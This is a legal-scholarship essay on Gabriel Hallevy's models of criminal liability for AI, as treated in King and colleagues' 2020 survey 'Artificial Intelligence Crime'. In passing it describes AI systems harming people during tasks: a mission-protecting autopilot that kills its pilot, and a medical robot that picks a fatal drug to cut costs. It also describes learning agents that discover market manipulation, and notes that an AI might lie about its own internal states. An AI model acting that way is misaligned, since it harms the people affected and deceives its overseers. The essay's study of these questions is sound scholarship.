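# Gabriel Hallevy's liability models in the 2020 survey "Artificial Intelligence Crime"

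## Why did the survey see AI crime as a problem for criminal liability?

AI crime is a criminal act or omission in which artificial intelligence (AI) plays an essential part. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* was the first systematic survey of the academic literature on the subject. It appeared online in February 2019 and in print in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2020. In it, Thomas King, Nikita Aggarwal, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford asked which threats from AI crime are both new and plausible, and what anyone can do about them.

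King and colleagues saw a problem partly because a court normally has to find forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind in the same person to convict them of a serious offence. If software carries out the conduct, and nobody intended or foresaw it, there may be no such person. For ways round this, they relied mostly on Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal lawyer at Ono Academic College in Israel, who had proposed three models of liability. In the perpetration-by-another model, a person commits a crime using the AI system as an instrument. In the natural-probable-consequence model, a person is liable for an offence by the system that they did not plan but should have foreseen. In the direct liability model, the AI system itself is the offender. *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (Hallevy, 2019) presents all three as ways to handle such cases "within the current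 definitions of criminal law", without new legislation on what a crime is.

The survey's reference list contains only one work by Hallevy, and it is not his best known. It is an article on unmanned vehicles, published in a special edition of the *Journal of Law, Information and Science* on the law of such vehicles (volume 21(2), 2011/2012). Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, had already set out the three models for AI in general, calling the first "perpetration-via-another". He then wrote a book on the subject in 2013, *When Robots Kill*, and another in 2015. The publisher's description of the 2015 book, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, lists a trading algorithm involved in fraud among its examples. It is a pity that the survey omits this book, because that example is close to the case the survey relies on most.

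### What the authors searched for, and where liability came up

King and colleagues searched Google Scholar, PhilPapers, Scopus, SSRN and Web of Science in October 2017. A general search on AI and crime mostly found work on using AI to prevent crime or enforce the law. So they took each area of crime listed in *Archbold*, the UK criminal practitioners' handbook, and searched for it together with terms for AI and the word "Ethics". Nine areas, including money laundering, motor vehicle offences and conspiracy, returned nothing significant. For each of the remaining five, they took the first 50 results from Google Scholar, and the other four databases together added only 40. There was little literature to survey in 2017, and requiring the word "Ethics" may also have excluded technical writing on criminal law that never uses it, although they later added papers by hand.

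King and colleagues then kept only acts and omissions that met three conditions. The crime had to be plausible, meaning that it had happened or probably would happen with existing technology. It had to be an offence in domestic law, which excluded war crimes and other international crimes, and they used English criminal law as the model. And AI had to be essential to it, meaning that the crime would probably not have happened without AI. In a footnote to the preprint, they compare this to transport between Paris and Rome. A traveller could walk, so transport is not strictly necessary, but hardly anyone would make the journey without it.

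From this material the authors drew four general threats:

- *Emergence*: an artificial agent, their term for software or a robot that acts with some autonomy and can learn, behaves in more complicated ways than its designers expected.
- *Liability*: the existing rules fail to reach anyone, which weakens the power of the law to deter crime and redress harm.
- *Monitoring*: investigators cannot detect the offence or trace it to a person.
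- *Psychology*: AI manipulates people, or encourages them to offend.

A table in the article maps these threats onto the five areas of crime. Liability is ticked for only two areas, which are also the only two ticked for emergence: offences against the person, and commerce, financial markets and insolvency. The overlap makes sense, because the law has most trouble finding a guilty person when the system has done something its makers did not expect. A smuggler who sends cocaine by unmanned submarine intends the crime. The police may never find out who launched the vessel, but that is a problem of evidence, so the survey lists drug offences under monitoring. An experiment by John Seymour and Philip Tully, one of the survey's two opening examples, is similar. They used machine learning to write phishing messages tailored to individual social media users, and a criminal who did the same would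 be guilty in the ordinary way.

The ticks record what other people had written by 2017, and according to the preprint, a blank cell does not mean the threat is absent. Still, the ticks suggest that the liability problem is narrower than the phrase "AI crime" implies.

### The guilty act and the guilty mind

The *actus reus* is the conduct element of a crime: a voluntary act, or a failure to act where the law requires action. The *mens rea* is the mental element. Some offences require intention, while for others knowledge, recklessness (taking an unjustified risk that one has noticed), or negligence (falling below the standard of a reasonable person) is enough. The mental element must also accompany the conduct. Someone who plans to kill an enemy, drops the plan, and later runs the enemy over by accident has not committed murder.

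The actus reus, the forbidden conduct in a crime, must be voluntary. A person whose arm jerks in a reflex does not act voluntarily, and it is unclear whether an artificial agent ever does. King and colleagues quote a 2014 paper by Pedro Freitas, Francisco Andrade and Paulo Novais, who point out that scholars have not agreed on what voluntariness means even in humans. If only the machine can carry out the forbidden conduct, there may therefore never be an actus reus.

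King and colleagues leave this point open and go on as if an artificial agent could perform the act. That seems the right choice, because the difficulty only arises if the court treats the machine's own behaviour as the act. A court could instead treat a person's decision to switch the system on as the act, and whatever the system did next as its result. Switching something on is plainly voluntary, so the case then depends on what that person intended or knew, which is the subject of most of the survey's argument.

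The argument about intention comes from McAllister (2017), *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, a student note in the *Minnesota Law Review* about interrogation robots and the United Nations Convention Against Torture. McAllister argues that such robots can "splinter a criminal act", so that a human has the mens rea (guilty mind) and the robot commits the actus reus (criminal act). The note opens with an example from *Star Wars*, in which Darth Vader wants information from Princess Leia and an autonomous droid does the torturing. King and colleagues add that this split becomes more likely as the agent becomes more autonomous.

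Vader is an easy case for perpetration-by-another, since he wants the prisoner to suffer and uses the droid to cause the suffering. It is harder if an officer who wants information tells a robot to obtain an answer, leaves the method to the robot, and the robot chooses pain. McAllister connects this with the "torture memos" that lawyers at the US Office of Legal Counsel wrote between 2002 and 2007. On their reading of American law, an interrogator who knew that severe pain would follow but had a different objective lacked the "specific intent" that torture requires. A robot that chooses its own methods would make this defence easier to use. McAllister also sees a problem with replying that the robot itself had the intention. The robot has no mens rea if courts refuse to believe that robots can intend anything, but if courts come to believe it, the humans involved may become harder to convict.

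The argument is strong where an offence requires a narrow kind of intention, but weaker where recklessness is enough. The English offence of torture requires that an official "intentionally inflicts" severe pain or suffering. In international criminal law, however, McAllister reports that recklessness can satisfy the intent requirement for torture. By that standard, an officer who sent the robot in despite foreseeing that it was likely to hurt someone would have a guilty mind.

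King and colleagues also discuss a second mental state, knowledge, and worry that nobody has it. A learning system may be so complex that its designer, developer and deployer all fail to predict the crime. The survey quotes the lawyer Rebecca Williams, who argued in written evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017 that complexity creates "a great incentive for human agents to avoid finding out" what a machine-learning system is doing, because ignorance lets them deny more.

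English law partly addresses this, because courts can treat someone who suspects the truth and deliberately declines to check as if they knew it. But the suspicion has to be specific. A developer who has only a general sense that learning systems sometimes misbehave probably does not suspect the particular offence, so the incentive Williams describes remains, but is weaker. The law could punish the failure to check by lowering the standard to recklessness or negligence. King and colleagues discuss those standards only later, with the natural-probable-consequence model, so their statement of the problem sounds more general than it is. It describes offences that require intention or knowledge, but many offences, including some forms of manslaughter, require less.

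### The market simulation

Market manipulation combines these difficulties because the offence, as the survey describes it, requires an intention to deceive. As evidence that an artificial agent could commit it, the survey cites a 2016 conference paper on a simulation by three computer scientists at King's College London. An earlier version, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), describes the simulation's design.

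The manipulation is spoofing. A trader places a large order without intending to fill it, other traders react to the apparent supply or demand, and the price moves. The trader then cancels the order and makes a real trade on the other side of the market. King and colleagues describe an agent that came to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. While exploring its options, the agent happened to place false orders. These were profitable, so it continued placing them.

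The 2015 version describes something less dramatic. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues represented a rising market as a small grid. Each square stands for a level of growth in a portfolio of two contracts, and the trader moves between squares by buying or selling. One blocked square stands for a contract that is hard to buy or sell because too few people are trading it. The trader can take four honest actions, do nothing, or take four actions that the researchers labelled manipulative, such as "Manipulative Buy". A manipulative action can move the blocked square out of the way. The trader loses one point for moving and gains one for reaching the target.

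The researchers then calculated the best action in every square. In most squares, spoofing was among the best actions, often tied with an honest trade. From one square, a spoofer could reach the target in two steps, while an honest trader needed four. When the researchers added fines that raised the deduction for a manipulative action to as much as 4.53 points, only honest trading remained optimal. Making the effect of spoofing uncertain worked less well. Even when a false order had a 10% chance of shifting the block, spoofing stayed optimal in some squares.

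They also compared strategies on closing prices of two American share indexes over 92-day periods. Spoofing earned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and buying and holding 5.83%. Spoofing's lead over honest trading is less than one percentage point, and the standard deviation for both strategies appears to be about six points, so this part of the evidence is weak.

The agent's spoofing was not emergent in the survey's sense. The researchers included it in the agent's list of actions. They found the best policy by value iteration, which calculates each square's value from known payoffs and probabilities, so the agent had nothing to explore. They acknowledge that manipulation might not have been optimal on other grids, which would have left them with nothing to analyse. The agent represented a human trader, because the researchers wanted to learn what tempts people to manipulate markets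 so that regulators could remove the temptation. King and colleagues cite the work as an example of trading agents that inadvertently collude with one another, but the 2015 model has only one agent.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports on a learning algorithm that had no built-in model of the market and trained on a limited sample of market data. The results suggest that such algorithms can discover profitable "round trips", in which a trader buys and sells, ends up with the same holdings as before, and gains from the effect of those trades on the price. The algorithm pursues whatever profit its objective rewards, without distinguishing legitimate gains from gains that damage the market. The market model was simplified, and this is not spoofing either, because a round trip needs no false orders. But here the algorithm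 did find the strategy for itself, so the survey's worry was reasonable, even though the experiment behind it did not show what the survey claimed.

Suppose, then, that an agent really does learn to spoof unaided, with nothing on its list except ordinary orders and cancellations. The elements of the offence would fall out like this:

| Party | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| The trading agent | Places the false orders and cancels them, though perhaps not "voluntarily" | No intention to deceive, in the view of King and colleagues |
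| The trader or firm running it | Switches the agent on, but places no false order in person | Wants a profit; does not intend or know of any deception |
| The programmer | Writes the learning rule and the reward | Does not intend spoofing, and may be unable to predict it |

Nobody in the table has both elements, but in the actual simulation somebody would have come much closer. A programmer who types "Manipulative Buy" into the list of actions knows what the program may do, and a firm that knowingly ran such a program could hardly claim ignorance. The gap in liability therefore depends on whether the machine found the crime without help, and on how far the people around it could have foreseen that.

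Price fixing raises a similar difficulty, which the survey discusses by drawing on the competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. If every seller's algorithm instantly matches a rival's price cut, no seller gains by cutting, so prices can stay high even though no human has agreed to anything. Algorithms can learn this pricing behavior by trial and error, even if no designer intended it.

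### Strict liability and the problem of many hands

Where a guilty mind is missing, legislators could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. King and colleagues note that civil law increasingly uses it for defective products such as medicines, and that a criminal version would fall on whoever deployed the artificial agent despite the risk that it might commit an offence. They link this to Floridi's earlier work on "faultless responsibility", which concerns systems in which many people's individually neutral actions add up to a wrong. Floridi proposed holding responsible everyone who made a difference to the outcome.

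Williams objects that a guilty mind is central to the criminal law's right to censure people, and that difficulty in proving it is no reason to drop the requirement. This objection is serious because a conviction publicly declares that someone did wrong and can send them to prison. Product liability only moves the cost of an accident to the party best placed to bear it. English law has many strict liability offences, but most are regulatory, and a fine for selling bad food is far less severe than a prison sentence for a robot's assault.

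The survey also considers a compromise in which the law lowers the mental threshold but still requires some fault. King and colleagues take an objection to this from McAllister, that the punishment for a serious offence, such as one against the person, may be both too light for the grave harm the victim suffered and disproportionate for a defendant who was barely to blame. They describe the first problem imprecisely when they say the victim is "not adequately compensated". Compensation is mainly a matter for civil law, and a victim could receive full damages whatever sentence the criminal court passed.

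On torture by interrogation robots, "Artificial Intelligence Crime" is more favourable to strict liability and suggests that it may offer a solution. The survey then identifies an obstacle that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues call the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. For an interrogation robot, the candidates include the person who commissioned and operated it, its developers, and even the legislators who allowed such machines or failed to prohibit them. A milder, real example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016 to send abusive messages. Critics blamed the company for releasing it on a platform known for harassment, while others put some of the blame on the users who had taught it.

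Strict liability does not solve this, because it removes the question of what the defendant was thinking but leaves open who the defendant should be. A statute can settle that by naming someone, such as the operator, but the operator will then sometimes be convicted for a developer's mistake. Floridi's rule avoids singling anyone out, but if the penalty is prison, it would mean imprisoning people whose own contribution was neutral. King and colleagues conclude that the existing doctrines of joint liability need extending or clarifying. In *Asking “Whodunnit?” in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a short account of the survey for the Oxford Internet Institute, Floridi (2019) insists that legal responsibility must stay with the humans who design, develop and deploy the technology, but concedes that there are questions about exactly where it begins and ends.

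## Can the AI system itself be held liable?

In Hallevy's direct liability model, the AI system itself is an offender. Hallevy argued for this in the 2010 article, which Müslüm Fincan translated into Turkish as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (Hallevy, 2018). The article opens with a death in a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. According to Hallevy, a robot wrongly identified a worker as a threat to its task, calculated that pushing him into a neighbouring machine was the most efficient way to remove the threat, and killed him. The case raises the question of who is liable for the killing.

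The story warrants some caution because an industrial robot of 1981 almost certainly could not recognise a person, let alone a threat. People can easily describe a machine's movements as if it had reasons for them, and much of the dispute over direct liability is about when such a description is good enough for a court.

### Two elements and nothing else

Hallevy argues that criminal liability requires only an external element (the actus reus) and an internal, mental element (the mens rea). People with hardly any creativity are liable for their crimes, so a machine's lack of creativity is no reason to exempt it. He does not require moral understanding either. A spider can bite someone and a parrot can repeat an insult, but neither commits a crime because both lack the mental element.

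On this view, the external element is easy to establish. If an AI system moves a hydraulic arm that strikes a bystander, the system has performed the conduct required for assault. Omissions are even simpler, because a system with a duty to act satisfies the element by doing nothing. However, a machine can have such a duty only if the law can bind it, which is the point in dispute.

The internal element is harder to establish, and Hallevy relies on definitions to do so. *International criminal law and autonomous weapons* (Ahern, 2015) quotes another of his articles, which defines knowledge as "the sensory reception of factual data and the understanding of that data". Cameras, microphones and touch sensors receive the data, and a processor analyses it much as a brain analyses what the eyes and ears supply. The specific intent for murder is the aim that a particular person should die, and a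 programmer can give a machine an aim. Machines may lack love, hatred and jealousy, but few offences require an emotion, and Hallevy makes an exception for those that do, such as hate crimes.

The law exempts young children and people with serious mental illness even when they carry out the forbidden act, which makes the argument harder to defend. Hallevy says that children were originally exempted because they could not grasp that their acts were wrong. He replies that most AI algorithms can analyse which actions are permissible and which are forbidden. The footnote for this claim cites work by Tang Howe Hing and Musa Mailah on a simulator for controlling a wheeled robot. But a robot can stay out of a forbidden area without understanding that entering it would be wrong. On other defences, Hallevy suggests that a malfunction might support a plea of insanity, and that a computer virus might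 affect a machine much as drink affects a person.

The precedent for holding an AI system liable is the corporation. According to Hallevy, people once feared corporations' power to commit crimes, and that fear fell considerably once corporations became subject to criminal law. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a Bar News article for Australian barristers, draws the same parallel. The corporate precedent establishes that an offender need not have a body or a brain. Whether it establishes more depends on where a corporation's guilty mind comes from.

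### An "odd consequence"

Hallevy's conclusion is more guarded than the argument suggests. In the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hallevy, 2015), Hallevy allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, "at least yet", but writes that "this odd consequence is inevitable" if the basic definitions of criminal law stay as they are.

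That is a conditional claim, so a reader can accept it and still think machine liability is a bad idea. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, groups Hallevy with the "expansionists" and calls him the AI "Believer". The preface reads more like a challenge to anyone who thinks criminal law already excludes machines to point to the definition that does so.

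One answer is that the definitions are also too vague to include machines. In a review of Hallevy's 2013 book *When Robots Kill*, Charney finds it unclear what a "strong AI" must be able to do at minimum. A thermostat receives temperature data and acts on it, so unless "understanding" requires more than that, a thermostat would count as knowing that the room is cold. Hallevy needs a standard that excludes the thermostat and the parrot but includes the AI system, and "parallel to human understanding" does not provide one.

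King and colleagues leave out the conditional. They write that "some argue for" direct liability, and quote Hallevy's claim that "the process of analysis in AI systems parallels that of human understanding". Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they take this to mean that one may for practical purposes treat any agent *as if* it had mental states.

The survey's "as if" reading has some basis, since Hallevy cites an essay by Dennett for the claim that machine and human processes are not very different. But it changes the argument. Hallevy claims that the machine actually satisfies the legal definition of knowledge, whereas "as if" sounds like a useful pretence, and no court should convict anybody on a pretence. (Dennett would not call it a pretence, because he thinks having a belief is little more than behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by treating you as if you had it.)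 The survey's version is therefore easier to reject than Hallevy's.

### Who counts as a person

King and colleagues write that a "fundamental limitation" of the model is that artificial agents have no legal personality, meaning they cannot hold rights and duties in law. This is true of present law, but it is a weak objection in principle, because legislatures gave companies legal personality and could give it to software.

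An AI system could also be given very little legal personality. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2019), the legal scholars Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor distinguish thick personality, which carries most of the rights and duties that humans have, from thin personality, which an entity has if even one legal norm gives it a right or a duty. Their example is slaves, who in late Roman law and in eighteenth-century America were subject to criminal law although they lacked most of a free person's rights. So an AI system could have duties under criminal law without owning property or having any claim to protection.

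AI systems' lack of legal personality is a stronger objection to Hallevy's claim that liability is "inevitable". Lagioia and Sartor hold that an AI system that satisfied both elements of an offence would still not be liable unless criminal law made it a legal person. Legislators would have to make that change, because the principle of legality forbids punishment without an existing law. The two elements define what an offence is, but not who can commit one. For example, a dog that attacks a postman perceives him, appears to understand where he is, and aims to bite him. By Hallevy's definitions the dog arguably has both knowledge and intention, yet modern law prosecutes the owner, if anyone.

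European legislators have so far not made AI systems themselves liable. The European Parliament raised the option of "electronic persons" in a February 2017 resolution, mainly so that robots could pay for damage they caused. Thomas Weigend notes in *Forms of Robot Liability* that the European Commission did not adopt the idea in its 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act, which instead regulates the marketing of certain AI devices and makes manufacturers and users responsible for harm. Sachoulidou (2024) found in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* that the EU had no major initiative to adapt criminal liability to AI and that most national legal systems had not adapted it either.

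Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI. Idaho's legislature passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's passed one in 2024 forbidding government bodies to grant or recognise such personhood. Neither statute changes the mental element of any crime. Hallevy could reply that "person" is one of the basic definitions. His conditional claim would then still stand, but it would mean only that machines will be liable unless the law excludes them.

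### Intentions, consciousness and meaning

The survey's other objections to holding a machine criminally liable concern the nature of machines. King and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo, who wrote in 2011 that, under the common legal view, robots cannot be criminally responsible because they "lack psychological components such as intentions or consciousness". The case for machine intentions is much stronger than the case for machine consciousness, so it helps to consider them separately.

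Lagioia and Sartor divide awareness of a situation into three levels: perceiving its elements, comprehending how they fit together, and projecting what will happen next. A self-driving car perceives pedestrians through its sensors. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, assessed a position and searched through the opponent's likely replies. These methods differ from human ones, but Lagioia and Sartor consider the functions the same.

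For intention, they use a design for software agents with three components:

- *Beliefs*: the information the agent has about the world.
- *Desires*: the outcomes it has the goal of bringing about, which may conflict.
- *Intentions*: the plans it has selected and is committed to carrying out.

Suppose a user tells such an agent to spend 15 minutes finding the cheapest copy of a song and then buy it. When the time is up, the agent has stored the information that one seller offers the best price, and has selected a plan to buy from that seller. Lagioia and Sartor say the agent believes that this seller has the best price and intends to buy from it. In their account, an internal state counts as a belief if the system adopts it because of some situation, and the state then helps make the system behave as the situation requires.

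Lagioia and Sartor's answer is better than Hallevy's because it specifies what to look for inside the machine. However, it works best for software whose designers built in a separate store for each component. A large neural network has no separate store for intentions, and Lagioia and Sartor acknowledge that its configuration may not reveal what a court needs. They suggest two other kinds of proof. The system could report its own states, but it might lie if lying served its goals. Or a court could presume that the system intended whatever it could foresee as highly likely. For human defendants, that presumption helps settle which intention somebody had, because nobody doubts that humans can have intentions. The prosecution would have to show that a machine can have them at all.

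The real case that "Artificial Intelligence Crime" discusses fits Hallevy's theory rather poorly. In 2014 a group of artists gave a program called the Random Darknet Shopper a weekly budget of $100 in Bitcoin and had it buy random items from an online black market for an exhibition. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills. The Swiss authorities seized the program and the drugs, then dropped the case because of the public interest in the questions the artwork raised. Buying the drugs was forbidden conduct, but a program that picks goods at random does not intend to buy drugs in particular.

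Lagioia and Sartor give a more useful hypothetical example, in which a medical robot gives a patient a fatal drug. In one version, the robot had no information about the patient's allergy. In the other, it had the information and chose the drug to save the cost of treatment. Even if nobody wants to prosecute the robot, the two failures need different repairs. In the first case, the robot needs better information or a narrower task. In the second, its designers have to stop it from adopting plans of that kind.

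The objection that AI systems lack consciousness is harder to answer. Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that culpability requires a guilty mind and that AI systems act without consciousness. Hallevy's definition of knowledge does not mention conscious experience. But such definitions were made only for conscious humans and organisations run by them, so consciousness may be missing only because nobody had needed to raise the question.

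King and colleagues raise a related objection about meaning. Following the philosopher John Searle, they say that computers manipulate symbols by their form and attach no meaning to them, so any meaning lies with the human operators. They add, from work by Taddeo and Floridi, that an artificial agent can connect a symbol only to other symbols. If Searle is right, more computing power will not give a computer the "understanding" in Hallevy's definition.

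There are two replies to the claim that symbols lead only to other symbols. First, a robot with a camera, such as a self-driving car, connects at least some of its symbols to things outside it, so the claim is less convincing for it than for a program that handles only text. Second, Lagioia and Sartor argue that humans and AI systems can share the relevant attitudes if both are described at a suitable "level of abstraction", a method they take from Floridi himself. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that meaning requires more than the right function. Criminal courts have never had to settle that question, and it seems unlikely that they could.

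This matters only for offences with a mental element. In English law, speeding is an offence whatever the driver knew, so an autonomous car could commit it without having a mind, if the car were a legal person.

### Borrowing a guilty mind

The survey is inconsistent about how much an artificial agent's lack of a mind matters. Its passage on torture argues that because artificial agents are "unthinking machines", they can bear neither moral responsibility nor liability. Later, King and colleagues concede that the law could impute a guilty mind to an agent that lacks one, just as it imputes employees' mental states to a corporation. That leaves the agent's lack of legal personality as the only remaining obstacle to holding it liable.

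"Artificial Intelligence Crime" may concede too much, because the corporate analogy is weakest where Hallevy's direct liability model would be most useful. When a court imputes a manager's intention to a company, the manager actually had that intention. Direct liability for an AI system is attractive when no human intended or foresaw the crime, but then the court has no guilty mind to impute. If some human did have one, the prosecutor can usually charge that person.

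Comparing AI systems to corporations has some value, since corporate liability does not always depend on one guilty employee. Australian federal law, for example, can find fault in a company's culture. Abbott and Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* explores analogies with corporate and strict liability for cases where an AI system causes harm and no identifiable human has acted criminally. But people create a company's culture and can change it. The nearest equivalent in an AI system would be its training or design, which is also the work of people.

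### Trial and punishment

One objection to holding an AI system liable is that it may be unable to defend itself. The survey quotes the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, who argued in 2008 that a subject unable to take the stand cannot contest the charge, which would "turn the punishment into discipline". On this view, a conviction is supposed to address someone who can answer back, and a court that convicts a machine that can't is only correcting a device.

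Companies cannot testify either, and they contest charges through directors and lawyers. A legislature could appoint a representative for an AI system, and current chatbots can put a defence into words, which they could not do in 2008. But a company has money and a future for its directors to defend, and it is unclear what a lawyer for the software would be protecting. Hildebrandt's objection is partly procedural, and a change in procedure could address that part, but the deeper part remains unless the machine has something at stake.

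King and colleagues also warn that holding an artificial agent *solely* liable would let the engineers, users and companies behind it escape blame, and so weaken deterrence. This objection does not apply to Hallevy's proposal, because he says the machine's liability adds to that of the programmer or user rather than replacing it. The machine and the human can be accomplices. His 2015 book has separate sections on "combined liabilities" for intentional offences, negligence and strict liability.

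The worry still applies in a narrower case, where no human is liable under any other rule and the machine is therefore the only defendant, whatever Hallevy intended. Convicting the machine then spares no one who would otherwise have been convicted, so deterrence is no weaker than before. But the conviction might satisfy the public and remove the pressure to extend liability to the people involved. Juries might also be more willing to acquit a programmer when they can blame a robot, much as McAllister feared that believing robots have intentions would make humans harder to convict.

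Whether punishing the machine would deter anything depends on how the machine works. Lagioia and Sartor compare a system that takes sanctions into account but has no moral motivation to a "partial psychopath", someone who can reason about self-interest but not about right and wrong. Courts generally hold such people responsible. Some scholars object that this violates their fundamental rights, but Lagioia and Sartor see no reason to extend that objection to machines unless machines have such rights too. They think a system able to recognise norms and weigh penalties could be responsive enough for criminal liability, and that whether to hold it liable should then depend on whether punishment would prevent harm.

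"Artificial Intelligence Crime" does not recommend holding the AI system itself liable under present arrangements. If legislators ever did so, it suggests, a trading system that broke the law could pay fines from a fund or lose access to a market. Owners and users would provide the fund's initial money, and the system's gains would add to it. The owners would then pay at least part of any fine, which would probably deter them more reliably than it would deter the software.

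## When can the people behind an AI system be held liable?

King and colleagues begin their discussion of the people behind an AI system with Floridi's "faultless responsibility", which would cover every engineer, user, vendor or company that made a difference to the outcome. Floridi took the mechanism partly from neural networks. During training, an error at the output passes back through the network and adjusts every connection that contributed to it. Floridi wanted responsibility to pass back through a group of people in the same way, whatever each of them intended or knew. People who know this rule in advance have a reason to be careful.

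King and colleagues say that the models they discuss next "move in this direction". The models place liability on humans, but only on the basis of what a particular person intended, knew or should have foreseen. Floridi's rule was meant to make such fault irrelevant, so it would reach more people than these models do.

### Using the machine as an instrument

The perpetration-by-another model requires intention. It extends an old rule about innocent agents, which the philosopher John Danaher explains in his 2016 essay *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Common law systems hold people responsible for crimes they commit through someone who cannot be responsible, typically because of mental illness, ignorance or youth. If a man hands a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is medicine, he is the murderer even though she gives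 the injection.

Hallevy puts the AI system in the nurse's place and gives two examples. In one, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night, when nobody is there. In the other, a user buys a servant robot that obeys its master's every order, and orders it to attack anyone who enters the house. Neither person's own actions fit the definition of arson or assault, but the law counts the robot's act as theirs, and they already have the intention. Hallevy compares the servant robot to a dog that attacks on command.

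Hallevy limits the perpetration-via-another model to systems that lack advanced abilities and to crimes that make no use of them. He says it does not fit when the system decides to commit an offence based on its own experience, or when nobody designed the software to commit that offence. Excluding crimes that nobody wanted is reasonable, but the limit on advanced abilities is harder to defend. If a fraudster tells a capable agent to empty a stranger's bank account and leaves the method to the agent, the fraudster still intended the theft, even if the agent uses every ability it has. Hallevy probably sets this limit because an advanced machine might itself be an offender under his direct liability model, so anyone who rejects that model can ignore the limit.

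Because intention is often hard to prove, King and colleagues draw on Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has worked on ethical constraints for military robots. Arkin argues that designers should be required to make machines refuse criminal orders, and that only the deployer should be able to explicitly override the refusal. King and colleagues infer that a deployer would then be liable only if they intended the harm by overriding a default of "can but will not do harm".

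An override would be useful evidence, but it proves only that the deployer wanted the machine to stop refusing. If the machine often refuses lawful orders by mistake, deployers will override it routinely, and a court will learn little from an override. The absence of an override is even weaker evidence, because a deployer can describe a crime to the machine as something harmless, or train the refusals out of a model whose weights are public. A trading agent that has no information about which orders are criminal will not refuse any. Courts should therefore treat an override as one sign of intention among others, and not require it.

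### Command responsibility

Under command responsibility, a military officer is liable for crimes committed by their forces if the officer knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. King and colleagues suggest that these forces could one day include artificial agents, such as McAllister's interrogation robot. If a commander hears that detainees keep leaving the robot's interview room injured and still leaves the robot in service, the commander is liable even if nobody wanted the detainees to be hurt.

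The command responsibility model probably came from McAllister, although the survey cites Hallevy's article on unmanned vehicles for all four of its models. Hallevy's 2010 and 2019 abstracts list only the other three. Feldman (2019), in *Killer cars*, reports the same three from another of Hallevy's articles, "I, Robot – I, Criminal". The survey's own passage on command responsibility cites McAllister and does not mention Hallevy. After discussing direct liability, King and colleagues also announce "the next two models" but describe three, possibly because they added command responsibility to a finished draft.

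Command responsibility covers cases that perpetration-by-another does not, although King and colleagues write that it "may even be seen as an instance of" the latter. People who commit a crime through someone else set it in motion and want it to happen. A commander who merely should have known about a crime may not have wanted it, and is at fault for failing to find out and intervene. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, deals with committing a crime "through another person" in Article 25 and with commanders in Article 28. Halajová, in an article on war crimes and autonomous weapons, also treats indirect perpetration and command responsibility as separate modes. The two overlap when a commander uses subordinates to commit a crime, but command responsibility is hardly needed in that case.

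The survey is wrong to give knowledge as the mental standard for command responsibility, because the doctrine also covers commanders who "should have known" about a crime. That is a negligence standard, so the doctrine is closer to the natural-probable-consequence model.

Command responsibility also covers less than the survey implies. In English law, it comes from a 2001 statute on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but the survey excluded international crimes such as these. King and colleagues also recommend the model for police forces. Under the Rome Statute, however, a civilian superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them, so an ordinary police chief who only should have known would not be liable.

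A more basic difficulty is that a commander is liable under this doctrine only if a subordinate has committed a crime. *War Torts*, a law review article on autonomous weapons, explains that if a violation of the law of war is a war crime only when somebody acts wilfully, these weapons cannot currently commit war crimes. In that case, the doctrine would not apply to the commander. A court could treat the robot as an ordinary weapon, but the deployer would then be liable only for harm that she intended or foresaw. This would remove the "should have known" standard, which was the doctrine's main attraction.

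### Offences nobody planned

Hallevy illustrates the natural-probable-consequence model with an autopilot programmed to protect its mission. The human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back. The autopilot classifies this as a threat to the mission and cuts off the pilot's air or fires the ejection seat, and the pilot dies. The programmer did not want the pilot to die, but a reasonable programmer would have restricted what the autopilot could do to a person.

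Under Hallevy's model, the programmer's liability depends on whether they were already committing a crime. A programmer who was merely careless is liable only for an offence of negligence, and only if the legal system has one that fits. For the pilot's death, that means negligent homicide at most. But if a programmer sends a robot to rob a bank and it kills someone who resists, Hallevy would convict the programmer of manslaughter or murder as if the killing had been deliberate, even though the programmer never told it to kill. He argues that anyone who sets out to commit a crime creates a danger that goes far beyond negligence.

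"Artificial Intelligence Crime" applies Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model where the developer and user "neither intend nor have a priori knowledge of an offence", which describes only the careless programmer. It leaves out people who plan one crime when the AI system also commits another, such as a gang that sets an agent to steal passwords and then finds that it has also blackmailed the victims. This omission leaves a gap, but it also avoids the weakest part of Hallevy's proposal. The survey also adds recklessness to the mental standard, whereas Hallevy's 2010 article requires only negligence.

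Hallevy took the natural and probable consequence rule from the law of accomplices, mainly from American cases. American courts have convicted one robber of an unplanned killing by another because the killing was a natural and probable consequence of the robbery. California, whose courts supplied some of those cases, abolished the rule for murder in 2018.

English law was already narrower, because an accomplice's liability for a companion's further crime depended on having actually foreseen that the companion might commit it. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that even this rule was a mistake. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the further crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention. If someone dies, an accomplice without that intention can still be guilty of manslaughter, provided that a reasonable person would have seen a risk of some harm.

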